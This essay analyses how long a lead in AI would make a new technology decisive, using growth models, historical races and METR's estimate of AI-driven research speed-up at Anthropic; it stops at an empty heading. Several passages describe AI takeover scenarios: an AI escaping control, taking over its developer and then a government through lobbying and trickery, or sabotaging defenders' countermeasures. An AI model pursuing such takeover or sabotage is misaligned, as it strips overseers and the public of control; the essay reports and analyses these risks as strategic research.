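# How large a lead in AI would make a new technology decisive against defenders with slightly weaker AI

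## What would make a lead in AI decisive?

Whoever has the most capable AI may be able to invent a technology that overpowers everyone else. How long a lead this would take is an open question, because opponents would also have AI, perhaps only months behind. Suppose one country's AI designs a new weapon today, and a rival's AI could design the same weapon in six months. If the weapon is software that works the same day, the first country has six months to use it before its rival can design it. But if the first country needs eight months to build enough of the weapons to matter, its rival will have had the design for two months before the attack, and may have found a way to blunt it even earlier.

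The answer matters to governments. In 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two analysts at the American policy research organisation RAND, identifies one expectation behind an all-out race to AGI, which is that the first state to build it will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage over its rivals. The winner would gain such an advantage only if its lead lasted long enough to use.

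### Decisive advantages and decisive technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its "technological and other advantages" are "sufficient to enable" it "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Destructive power alone is not enough, since an actor that can wreck the world cannot necessarily rule it, as the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a government might hold such an advantage for years and never use it, out of caution or scruple.

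Bostrom's "other advantages" could include money, spies, persuasion and industrial capacity. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes a purely economic version, in which the leader uses its gains to make further gains until the follower can no longer contest its position, without relying on any single invention. A decisive technology is a narrower concept, meaning one that would by itself let its owner defeat all opponents before they could counter it. The nearest published equivalent is the "decisive wonder weapon" that RAND's Jim Mitre described to a US Senate subcommittee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave the example of an AI so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in an enemy's computer defences that its first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return. Such an attack might well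 leave the enemy's missiles working, and it would be decisive in the full sense only if it or something else disabled them too. Mitre also cautioned that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a new technology has tended to matter more than reaching the breakthrough first.

The leader is the actor, human or AI, with the most capable AI system at a given time. A follower is any other developer or state with advanced AI. A defender is anyone who would have to use whatever AI they have to withstand the leader's new technology. Many defenders are not followers. A water company or a small country, for example, develops no advanced AI and relies on what it can rent or download, so it may be much further behind the leader than the second-best laboratory is.

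Which AI models a defender can rent or download depends on how developers release them. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for the term, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as better ones appear. Some frontier models are closed, which means that users can reach them only through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and then run or modify it. A defender that relies on a closed model needs whoever controls it to keep providing access, and that may be the leader. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies, but open-weight models are usually weaker.

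Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and estimates of its length run from days to years. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) uses "hard takeoff" for the fast version, in which an AI becomes superhuman in a relatively short time and humans can no longer control it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) takes the slower version, soft takeoff, to mean something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. At either speed, a lot would happen in a month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Kokotajlo put the lead needed in a soft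 takeoff at 0.3 to 3 years. Both are guesses at the required lead, the shortest lag at which a given technology would still be decisive.

### Three measures of a lead

A lead in AI can mean the lag, which is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. It can also mean the capability gap, which is the difference in what two AI systems can do at the same moment, or a stock of discoveries that only the leader knows about.

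These are easy to confuse. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called it his "big mistake" to have treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in clock time in his 2019 essay. An example with invented numbers shows how the first can grow while the second shrinks. Suppose a follower has made 100 useful discoveries and adds ten a year, while the leader has those 100 and 20 more. The leader has 20 secrets and is two years ahead. Later, AI has sped up everybody's research. The follower now has 1,000 discoveries and adds 120 a year, while the leader has the same 1,000 and 60 more. The leader's stock of secrets has tripled, but its lead in time has fallen from two years to six months.

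We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the capability gap has grown or shrunk. The leader used to know 20% more than the follower and now knows 6% more, so the two might well score closer together on a broad test than before. But if one of the sixty secrets is the principle behind a new weapon, a similar average score does little to protect a defender against it. After six months the follower will have as many discoveries as the leader has today, but they need not be the same ones. A follower could therefore match the leader in general ability and still lack the discovery behind the weapon.

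Comparisons of real models also show that a lead in time is different from a lead in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. Eight points is also about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart, so points evidently do not convert into months at a fixed rate. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for computer security in October 2026.

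A published lag of this sort measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level. The defender in the opening example needs to know how long it will take to reach the leader's current level. These two figures are the same only as long as the lag stays constant.

### Why the defenders' AI matters

Whether a technology is decisive depends on the opponents it is used against. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939, moved back in time, would probably have defeated the entire world of 1910, even though it lost the war it fought against its contemporaries.

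By the time anyone has a vastly superhuman AI, the followers will have something nearly as good, and some of what their own AI invented along the way will be in use. Much writing about superintelligence overlooks this and in effect pits such an AI against today's hospitals, software and air defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised this objection to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was, even though the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029.

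Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI capability as a series of numbered levels. Believers in a race to AGI seem to assume that at some level an AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below, even those just one level down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a one-level lead would ever be decisive. They suggest that an actor at level 30 may be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals who are only slightly behind. Because the levels measure capability, the argument leaves open how many months of lead would amount to fifteen levels, and in a fast takeoff it might not be many.

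A small gap in general ability does not guarantee safety either. Sotala argued that where attack is easier than defence, a relatively small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the leader's best method of attack beats the defenders' protection against that method, which a comparison of overall capability could miss. Even if the defenders' AI can design a countermeasure, they still have to build it and put it where people need it.

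### Two kinds of leader

The leader could be a state or company directing an AI that follows instructions, or it could be an AI acting against human wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the second case a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The literature often uses "decisive strategic advantage" for both cases, but Rendall and colleagues distinguish them. They write that a state with such an advantage could replace today's anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself be at the top of that hierarchy.

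A government trying to take over the world would not need the same technology as an AI trying to do so. The government needs the world and its own population to survive. Sotala notes that nations generally avoid using engineered pandemics because the disease could easily spread back to their own people, and that an AI with no biological parts might not have this worry. But an AI needs electricity and machinery. If it destroyed the economy that supplies them before it could run its own, it would gain nothing, unless it already expected humans to shut it down and had little to lose. So a pathogen that is nearly useless to a conquering state might be decisive for an AI with a robot workforce, and the two would need different leads.

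A defender facing an AI that has turned on its developers, rather than a hostile state, also has to consider whether its own AI has the same fault, because developers train their systems in similar ways. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. If he is right, a laboratory three months behind in raw capability could be considerably further behind in AI that anyone could safely use for defence. The lag that matters for a defender is in AI it can trust, and no general capability score measures that.

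The humans in the lead may also lose control of their AI without noticing. Rapid self-improvement by AI is the most likely source of a very large lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it also raises the chance that no human group stays in control of the leading systems. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo imagines AIs taking over the corporation that built or bought them. The corporation then uses advanced technology to help it take over its own government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery. An outside observer would think the company was in the lead.

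In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that a six-month lead is probably too big. He feared that a superintelligence would defeat defenders that far behind by thinking of a strategy they had missed or by sabotaging their countermeasures. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff, replied that rolling out physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would both take years, so a six-month delay "seems fine".

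## Why might months matter when past leads of years did not?

A six-month lead in weapons has seldom been decisive. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not come to dominate the world. People who worry about short leads in AI expect far more progress each month than in the past. If researchers with AI could do in one year what once took sixty, a rival six months behind would be thirty years behind at the old rate of progress, and armies that far behind tend to lose.

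### Takeoff speed and the gap between rivals

Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, where he compared the length of takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has begun. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate the rest. For takeoffs of intermediate length, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

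To find out what gap is usual, he looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
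| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom calls the gaps very approximate, because which two achievements count as equivalent is often arbitrary. For example, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in it in 1953, and his table gives that date. But the 36-month gap he reports fits only the 1955 test, the first Soviet test in which fusion supplied most of the power. Counting from 1953 would cut the gap from three years to about one.

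All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Gaps in the distant past were much longer. China, for example, kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years. Bostrom suspected that mathematical discoveries might be a better guide to AI, since using them requires no new infrastructure. In the one case he describes, the lag was a few years. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography from the early 1970s, and academics found them in 1976 and 1978.

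If takeoff lasts about a year, a six-month lead could let the leader dominate the follower even though their takeoffs overlap, because progress may be much faster at the end than at the beginning. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else's work on it combined. It then needs only three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader gets there in month 12, and the follower does not reach the crossover until month 15, so the leader has three months to disable its rival before then.

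One of Bostrom's simple growth models gives an idea of how far apart the two could be. Before the crossover, capability doubles every 18 months, so a leader six months ahead is about 26% more capable than its follower. After the crossover, the AI's own work adds to everyone else's and growth speeds up. If *I* is capability as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and *t* is the number of months since then, the model's equation has the solution

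*I* = 1 / (2^(1 − *t*/18) − 1).

In Bostrom's model, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold just before month 18. A follower six months behind on the same curve has by then improved only about fourfold, so the leader is some 260 times more capable. Bostrom meant the model purely as an illustration, and its curve reaches infinity at month 18, which no real system could do. But it shows that a constant lag can produce a very large capability gap if growth accelerates sharply enough.

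### Dividing thirty years by the speed-up

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argues that a lead could be decisive even in a slower takeoff, in which many projects advance together. He applies the Elo rating to countries at war. In chess, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier, and he guesses that Germany in 1939 was one example. He also notes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks only ammunition would limit how many thirty-year-old planes a modern air force could shoot down.

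No country ever got thirty years ahead of all the others. A few were always at the front, and they kept each other in check. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, thirty years of progress would take only 0.3 to 3 years, and a lead of that length looks much easier to get. For example, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world, though he later corrected his account of how a project would build up the lead.

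The calculation behind his range is a division:

required lead = threshold in years of ordinary progress ÷ speed-up.

Thirty years is 360 months, so for a six-month lag to equal thirty years of progress at the usual rate, progress has to be 60 times faster than usual. A four-month lag requires a 90-fold speed-up, and an eight-month lag requires a 45-fold one. The other rows below use different thresholds.

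| If the threshold is | Speed-up needed for a 4-month lag | For 6 months | For 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 years | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 years | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| 60 years | 180 | 120 | 90 |

The thirty-year threshold is a guess, so these figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how far ahead one side must be, in years of ordinary progress, to beat the whole world. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, chose thirty after considering a handful of cases. If the real figure is sixty, every speed-up in the thirty-year row doubles.

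Readers can also easily lose track of which speed-up is being assumed. In the scenario at the end of his essay, Kokotajlo writes that a six-month lead would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His figures require progress to be 30 to 300 times faster. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the same lead would be like 5 to 50 years. He may have meant that progress had sped up further by that stage of the scenario, but the difference matters at the slow end, because five years of ordinary progress is well short of his threshold.

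### The Gulf War as a yardstick

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, bases his threshold for a decisive lead on the Gulf War of 1991 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers to overcome such defenses. The American-led coalition had at most about as many troops as Iraq, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks lost on Iraq's side. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

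He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and concludes that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was in the Gulf War. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, which matches the coalition's lead. A one-year lead would equal only ten years, and progress would have to be 20 to 30 times faster than usual for it to match.

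His suggestion that a lead of months might be enough depends instead on a rapid takeoff. He thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had deployed such systems widely. This argument is closer to Bostrom's than to Kokotajlo's, because it depends on how sharply capability rises during takeoff. The Gulf War provides little evidence for it.

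Dominating the world would also take more than winning a war in the desert. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left the Iraqi government in power. Ten years later the United States invaded Afghanistan. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that most of the serious weapons there dated from the war against the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989. The reader estimated the technological gap at close to thirty years, but the invasion still ended in political defeat.

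Neither of those opponents had nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even technologically very powerful states imposing their preferences on less advanced ones. If he is right, the lead needed to defeat a nuclear power is larger than the 1910 and Iraq cases suggest. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would overcome even nuclear forces, but the Gulf War provides no evidence either way.

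### The American nuclear monopoly

The obvious historical test is the roughly four years between the first American atomic test, on 16 July 1945, and the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage, but a two-year lead would not. He thought any other technology would need a much longer lead than four years, and asked to hear from people who knew the history better.

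Several readers replied in the discussion of that post that the United States had too few bombs to subdue the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. As late as 1948 it had fewer than 100, each of around 20 kilotons. One reader, citing the writer Eric Schlosser, put the number that year at barely a dozen, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. The Soviet Union had also already survived worse than the loss of a few cities. A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, noted that the Soviets had lost much of their army and most of their manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and recovered.

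The Americans would also have struggled to get the bombs to their targets. Only slow, heavy bombers could carry them, and new jet fighters could have shot many of these down. The Soviet nuclear programme was scattered across secret sites, and the Americans would have needed precise missiles or thermonuclear bombs to destroy it. They had neither. If the Americans had bombed Moscow, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. The Americans would also have needed to keep some bombs in reserve rather than use them all in a first strike.

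John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and for a few years the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten one. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, offering to give up its nuclear monopoly and place the technology under a United Nations agency. Stalin turned this down because the Americans and their allies could easily outvote him there. In 1948, still without a bomb, he blockaded Berlin.

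Unlike those who thought the American nuclear monopoly useless, Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. It could have put all its effort into building up its nuclear arsenal, then threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival's nuclear programme. Carrying out the threat would have done almost unthinkable human, moral and political harm.

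Uncertainty probably also played a part. Some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb, which gave them little reason to hurry. One of Christiano's readers concluded that the United States had an advantage, but that it would have taken ten years, not four, to become one American leaders could recognise as decisive.

The American nuclear monopoly is therefore weaker evidence against short leads being decisive than it seems. It shows that four years was too short for a cautious democracy that produced bombs slowly and did not know how long it had. Faster production or a more ruthless leader might have changed the result. Bostrom expects an AI with a comparable advantage to be less reluctant to use it than a human government. It might accept gambles that people would refuse, and a single unified agent would have no fellow conspirators to fear. A first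 strike would also be much more tempting than it was for the Americans in 1948 if a country's technological lead were large enough to let it disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone.

Another reader thought the bomb was a poor analogy for AI because the United States could not mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas anyone can copy a finished program immediately. That difference applies to a software weapon, but not to a new missile or drone, which would have to be manufactured.

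### Supply chains and factories

A military lead may also be hard to separate from the economy that supports it. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that the Germany of 1939, moved back to 1910, would soon have lost most of its ability to fight. Europe would have fallen as fast as the German tanks could arrive, the reader wrote, but the tanks would have run out of petrol. Germany depended on foreign trade that did not exist in 1910. It had begun the war without enough fuel or munitions in reserve to conquer Europe, and 1910 industry could not have supplied fuel and steel of the quality or in the quantities its forces needed.

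Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have taken Western Europe before its economy collapsed and then lived off what it captured. Failing that, he said, it could have reorganised its economy in a year or two and gone on to conquer the world. Neither he nor the objector claimed to be sure. The objection makes it doubtful that any number of years can measure military strength on its own, though it does not show that thirty years is the wrong number.

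A leader in AI could have the same problem. Its AI might design a weapon that depends on materials, components and machine tools that no one yet makes. The leader would then be thirty years ahead in designs but not very far ahead in weapons its soldiers could use.

The conversion table assumes that AI speeds up everything equally. Suppose instead that AI makes research 60 times faster but weapons production only 5 times faster. A six-month lead then gives the leader thirty years' worth of new designs but only two and a half years' worth of production. Two and a half years into its nuclear monopoly, at the start of 1948, the United States had fewer than 100 bombs. How much slower production limits the leader depends on the technology, because a much better design can make up for small numbers and some weapons need hardly any manufacturing.

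In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner himself expects explosive progress to begin in AI research and spread to robotics and other sciences within years, followed by an industrial explosion. For at least part of that time, designs would arrive much faster than factories could build them. If the leader were only months ahead, its followers might catch up on the designs before its own factories had changed much. If robots could build more robot factories quickly, production would come closer to the speed of research, and the table would become a better guide.

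### Countries and companies

Kokotajlo based his thirty-year threshold on the great powers, which already made up a sizeable part of the world they were supposed to conquer. Another reader pointed out that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year is only about 1/100,000 of the world economy. It would have to double roughly seventeen times to match the rest of the world, and a threshold that suits Germany is little help in estimating how long that would take.

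In reply, Kokotajlo brought up Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. When Grace's reading group had debated this example earlier, some participants pointed out that European diseases were a large part of why the Spaniards won, and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the few hundred Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in charge afterwards. This is plausible, but it makes Cortés a better example of political skill than of a decisive technology.

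Christiano doubted that a company could do it. A company that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the income from selling them, so it has less to spend on chips, energy and other people's technology than competitors who trade. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, it would already have to account for a large part of the world's spending, and Christiano thought anything that big would be better described as a coalition of states. In Grace's reading group, he had argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times more productive. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

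He made an exception for very fast and unexpected change. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as a special case.

He largely agreed with Kokotajlo about states. In his reply to the 2019 essay, he wrote that it would not be crazy for a major power to pull ahead technologically until it could win a war handily, and that this will tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerates. Kokotajlo accepted that a decisive strategic advantage is significantly more likely if a government is involved. A government can tax an economy that AI is making rich and spend the money on a secret project, which then never has to sell anything to keep up.

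## Does a lead grow or shrink as AI speeds up research?

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are already fairly common, and that a project with such a lead early in takeoff was more likely to extend it than to lose it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he still held that a shorter lead would be enough, but he gave up the claim about keeping it because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Faster research also shortens the time a follower needs to catch up.

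Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that nobody else has. A follower that finds 30 ideas a year needs three years to catch up. If AI raises the follower's pace to 300 ideas a year, it needs only 0.3 years. The leader still has 90 secret ideas, but its lead in time is a tenth as long. To be three years ahead at the new pace, it would need 900 secret ideas.

### Private and shared research

In Kokotajlo's model, the more ideas a project can use, the faster it makes progress. A project can publish a new idea for everyone to use, or keep it secret until someone else rediscovers it.

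If every project keeps everything secret, the leader's stock of ideas grows faster than the follower's, because the leader started with more. The follower still goes through the same stages at the same speed, only later. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first.

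Real projects learn a lot from outside, so Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets 90% from public research. Public research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The front car's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in seconds, because the wind speeds up both cars at the same moment rather than at the same point on the ramp.

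Suppose public research produces 27 ideas a year, the leader adds 3 of its own and the follower adds 2. The follower gains 29 ideas a year, so a lead of 90 ideas puts the leader about three years ahead. If all research then runs ten times faster for a year, the leader finds 30 ideas of its own and the follower finds 20, so the lead grows to 100 ideas. But the follower is now gaining 290 ideas a year, so a lead of 100 ideas puts the leader only about four months ahead.

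Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for a small share of general progress would struggle to stay three years ahead throughout a soft takeoff. Staying that far ahead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

The correction matters because the required lead and the actual lead can shrink together. Kokotajlo's threshold is thirty years of ordinary progress, or 900 ideas at 30 ideas a year. A leader with 90 secrets is three years ahead, a tenth of what it needs. If everybody's research becomes ten times faster, the required lead falls to three years, but the actual lead falls to 0.3 years, which is still a tenth. If the lead instead stays at three years, as it does for the two cars on a windless ramp, it matches the required lead and becomes decisive.

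A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. He answered "maybe" and admitted that his own model was a bit rough. He wanted data on whether the years needed for a decisive advantage had fallen proportionally as the number of ideas per year rose. Because nobody has ever conquered the world, such data would be hard to collect, and he offered none.

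He made an exception for a project that does a large share of the research. If 30% of the strategically relevant progress happened inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30% figure.

Another reader doubted that ideas are interchangeable. In each new field the easy discoveries come first, so progress starts fast and then slows. Projects that start in different fields would end up with different strengths, which a count of ideas would not show.

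### What a constant lag is worth

If a follower repeats the leader's progress *L* months later, its ability today is what the leader's was *L* months ago. The capability gap is however much the leader has improved since then. If ability doubles every *d* months, then

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(*L*/*d*).

If AI ability doubles every eight months, a leader six months ahead is about 1.7 times as able as the follower. If ability doubles every four months and the lead is still six months, the leader is about 2.8 times as able, because doubling the pace squares the ratio.

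On one well-known measure, a six-month lead now means a larger gap than it used to. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but for recent models it doubles about every three and a half. A model six months behind the leader would once have managed tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, but at the newer pace it would manage tasks less than a third as long. These ratios compare task lengths and don't measure how much more easily the leader could win a war.

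As long as the doubling time stays fixed, so does the ratio. If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio rises, as it did in Bostrom's model. A simpler example is ability that grows in proportion to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date now and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The leader has *T* − *t* months left before that date and the follower has *L* more, so the ratio is

1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*).

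| Months the leader has left before *T* | Leader's ability relative to a follower six months behind |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 |

Nothing about the follower's position in the race changes between the top row and the bottom one. It is six months behind in both.

Buterin made the same distinction on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. His worst case was a sudden jump, such as the discovery of nanotechnology or a way to increase computing power a hundredfold. Whoever made the jump could immediately use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. Neither formula would help much in this case, because the gap would depend on whether the follower had made the same discovery, and its lag before the jump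 might be a poor predictor of that.

Physical limits would end such growth before *T*. A chip can do only so many operations a second, experiments take time, and more chips require more factories and electricity. Suppose the leader follows the accelerating curve until one month before *T* and then hits a physical limit, when it is seven times as able as its follower. The follower keeps improving, so the ratio falls to four after three months, two after five months, and one after six months. The leader therefore has a few months to use its advantage or stop the follower from catching up, much like Bostrom's leader, which had three months to disable a rival.

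### Whose research speeds up?

Whether the lag really stays constant depends on who gets the faster research, and when. Take the six-month lag and eight-month doubling time again, and let AI cut the doubling time to four months. A year later, the leader's position could be any of these:

| Whose research speeds up | Lag | Leader's ability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects', on the same day | 3 months | 1.7 |
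| Each project's, once its own AI is good enough | 6 months | 2.8 |
| Only the leader's | 18 months | 4.8 |

Both projects would speed up on the same day, as with Kokotajlo's wind, if the follower could rent the leader's best model for its own research or if the methods were public. If each project has to build its own AI researcher, the follower speeds up six months after the leader, as with the two cars. Only the leader would speed up if it kept its best research AI to itself and the follower could not build an equivalent, perhaps for lack of chips. The 18 months in the last row is the time the follower would need, at its old pace, to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year. If the follower doubled its speed at that point, it would need only nine months.

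Real followers will face a mix of these situations. For example, a laboratory that sells access to a good model but uses a better one internally speeds up everyone's research, but its own the most.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence about how much AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate drew on internal data that outsiders do not normally see.

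Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They relied heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI capability index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

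If the pace has doubled, a follower still six months behind is missing as much progress as a follower a year behind used to. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, a six-month lag equals about eight months of progress at the old pace, and at the upper figure of 3, eighteen months. These figures are for progress in AI, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and don't show how much faster anyone could develop a missile. They are also far below the sixtyfold speed-up that would make six months equal to thirty years.

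METR's figures do not settle whether Anthropic's lead has grown. METR's estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of the others. METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either measurement problem could explain the lower estimate without a growing lead.

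There is better evidence that some of the relevant knowledge is private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right that this information could speed up its rivals, they do not yet have all the ideas behind its faster progress. In Kokotajlo's model, a leader stays ahead when everyone speeds up because it has ideas its rivals lack.

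AI itself probably causes most of the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, put the algorithmic speedup at two to three times. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments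 matter equally, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Even that would not be enough for long, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and AI then has to provide more and more help to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra's best guess was that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast, though she considered much higher or lower figures plausible. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

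Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If she is right, a follower without a comparable research AI could not compensate by hiring and would have to build, rent or steal one. She also warns that the acceleration might compound, in which case a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away. But new discoveries also get harder to make, which works against compounding, and one year is too little data to tell which effect will be stronger.

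### How far could better software take the leader?

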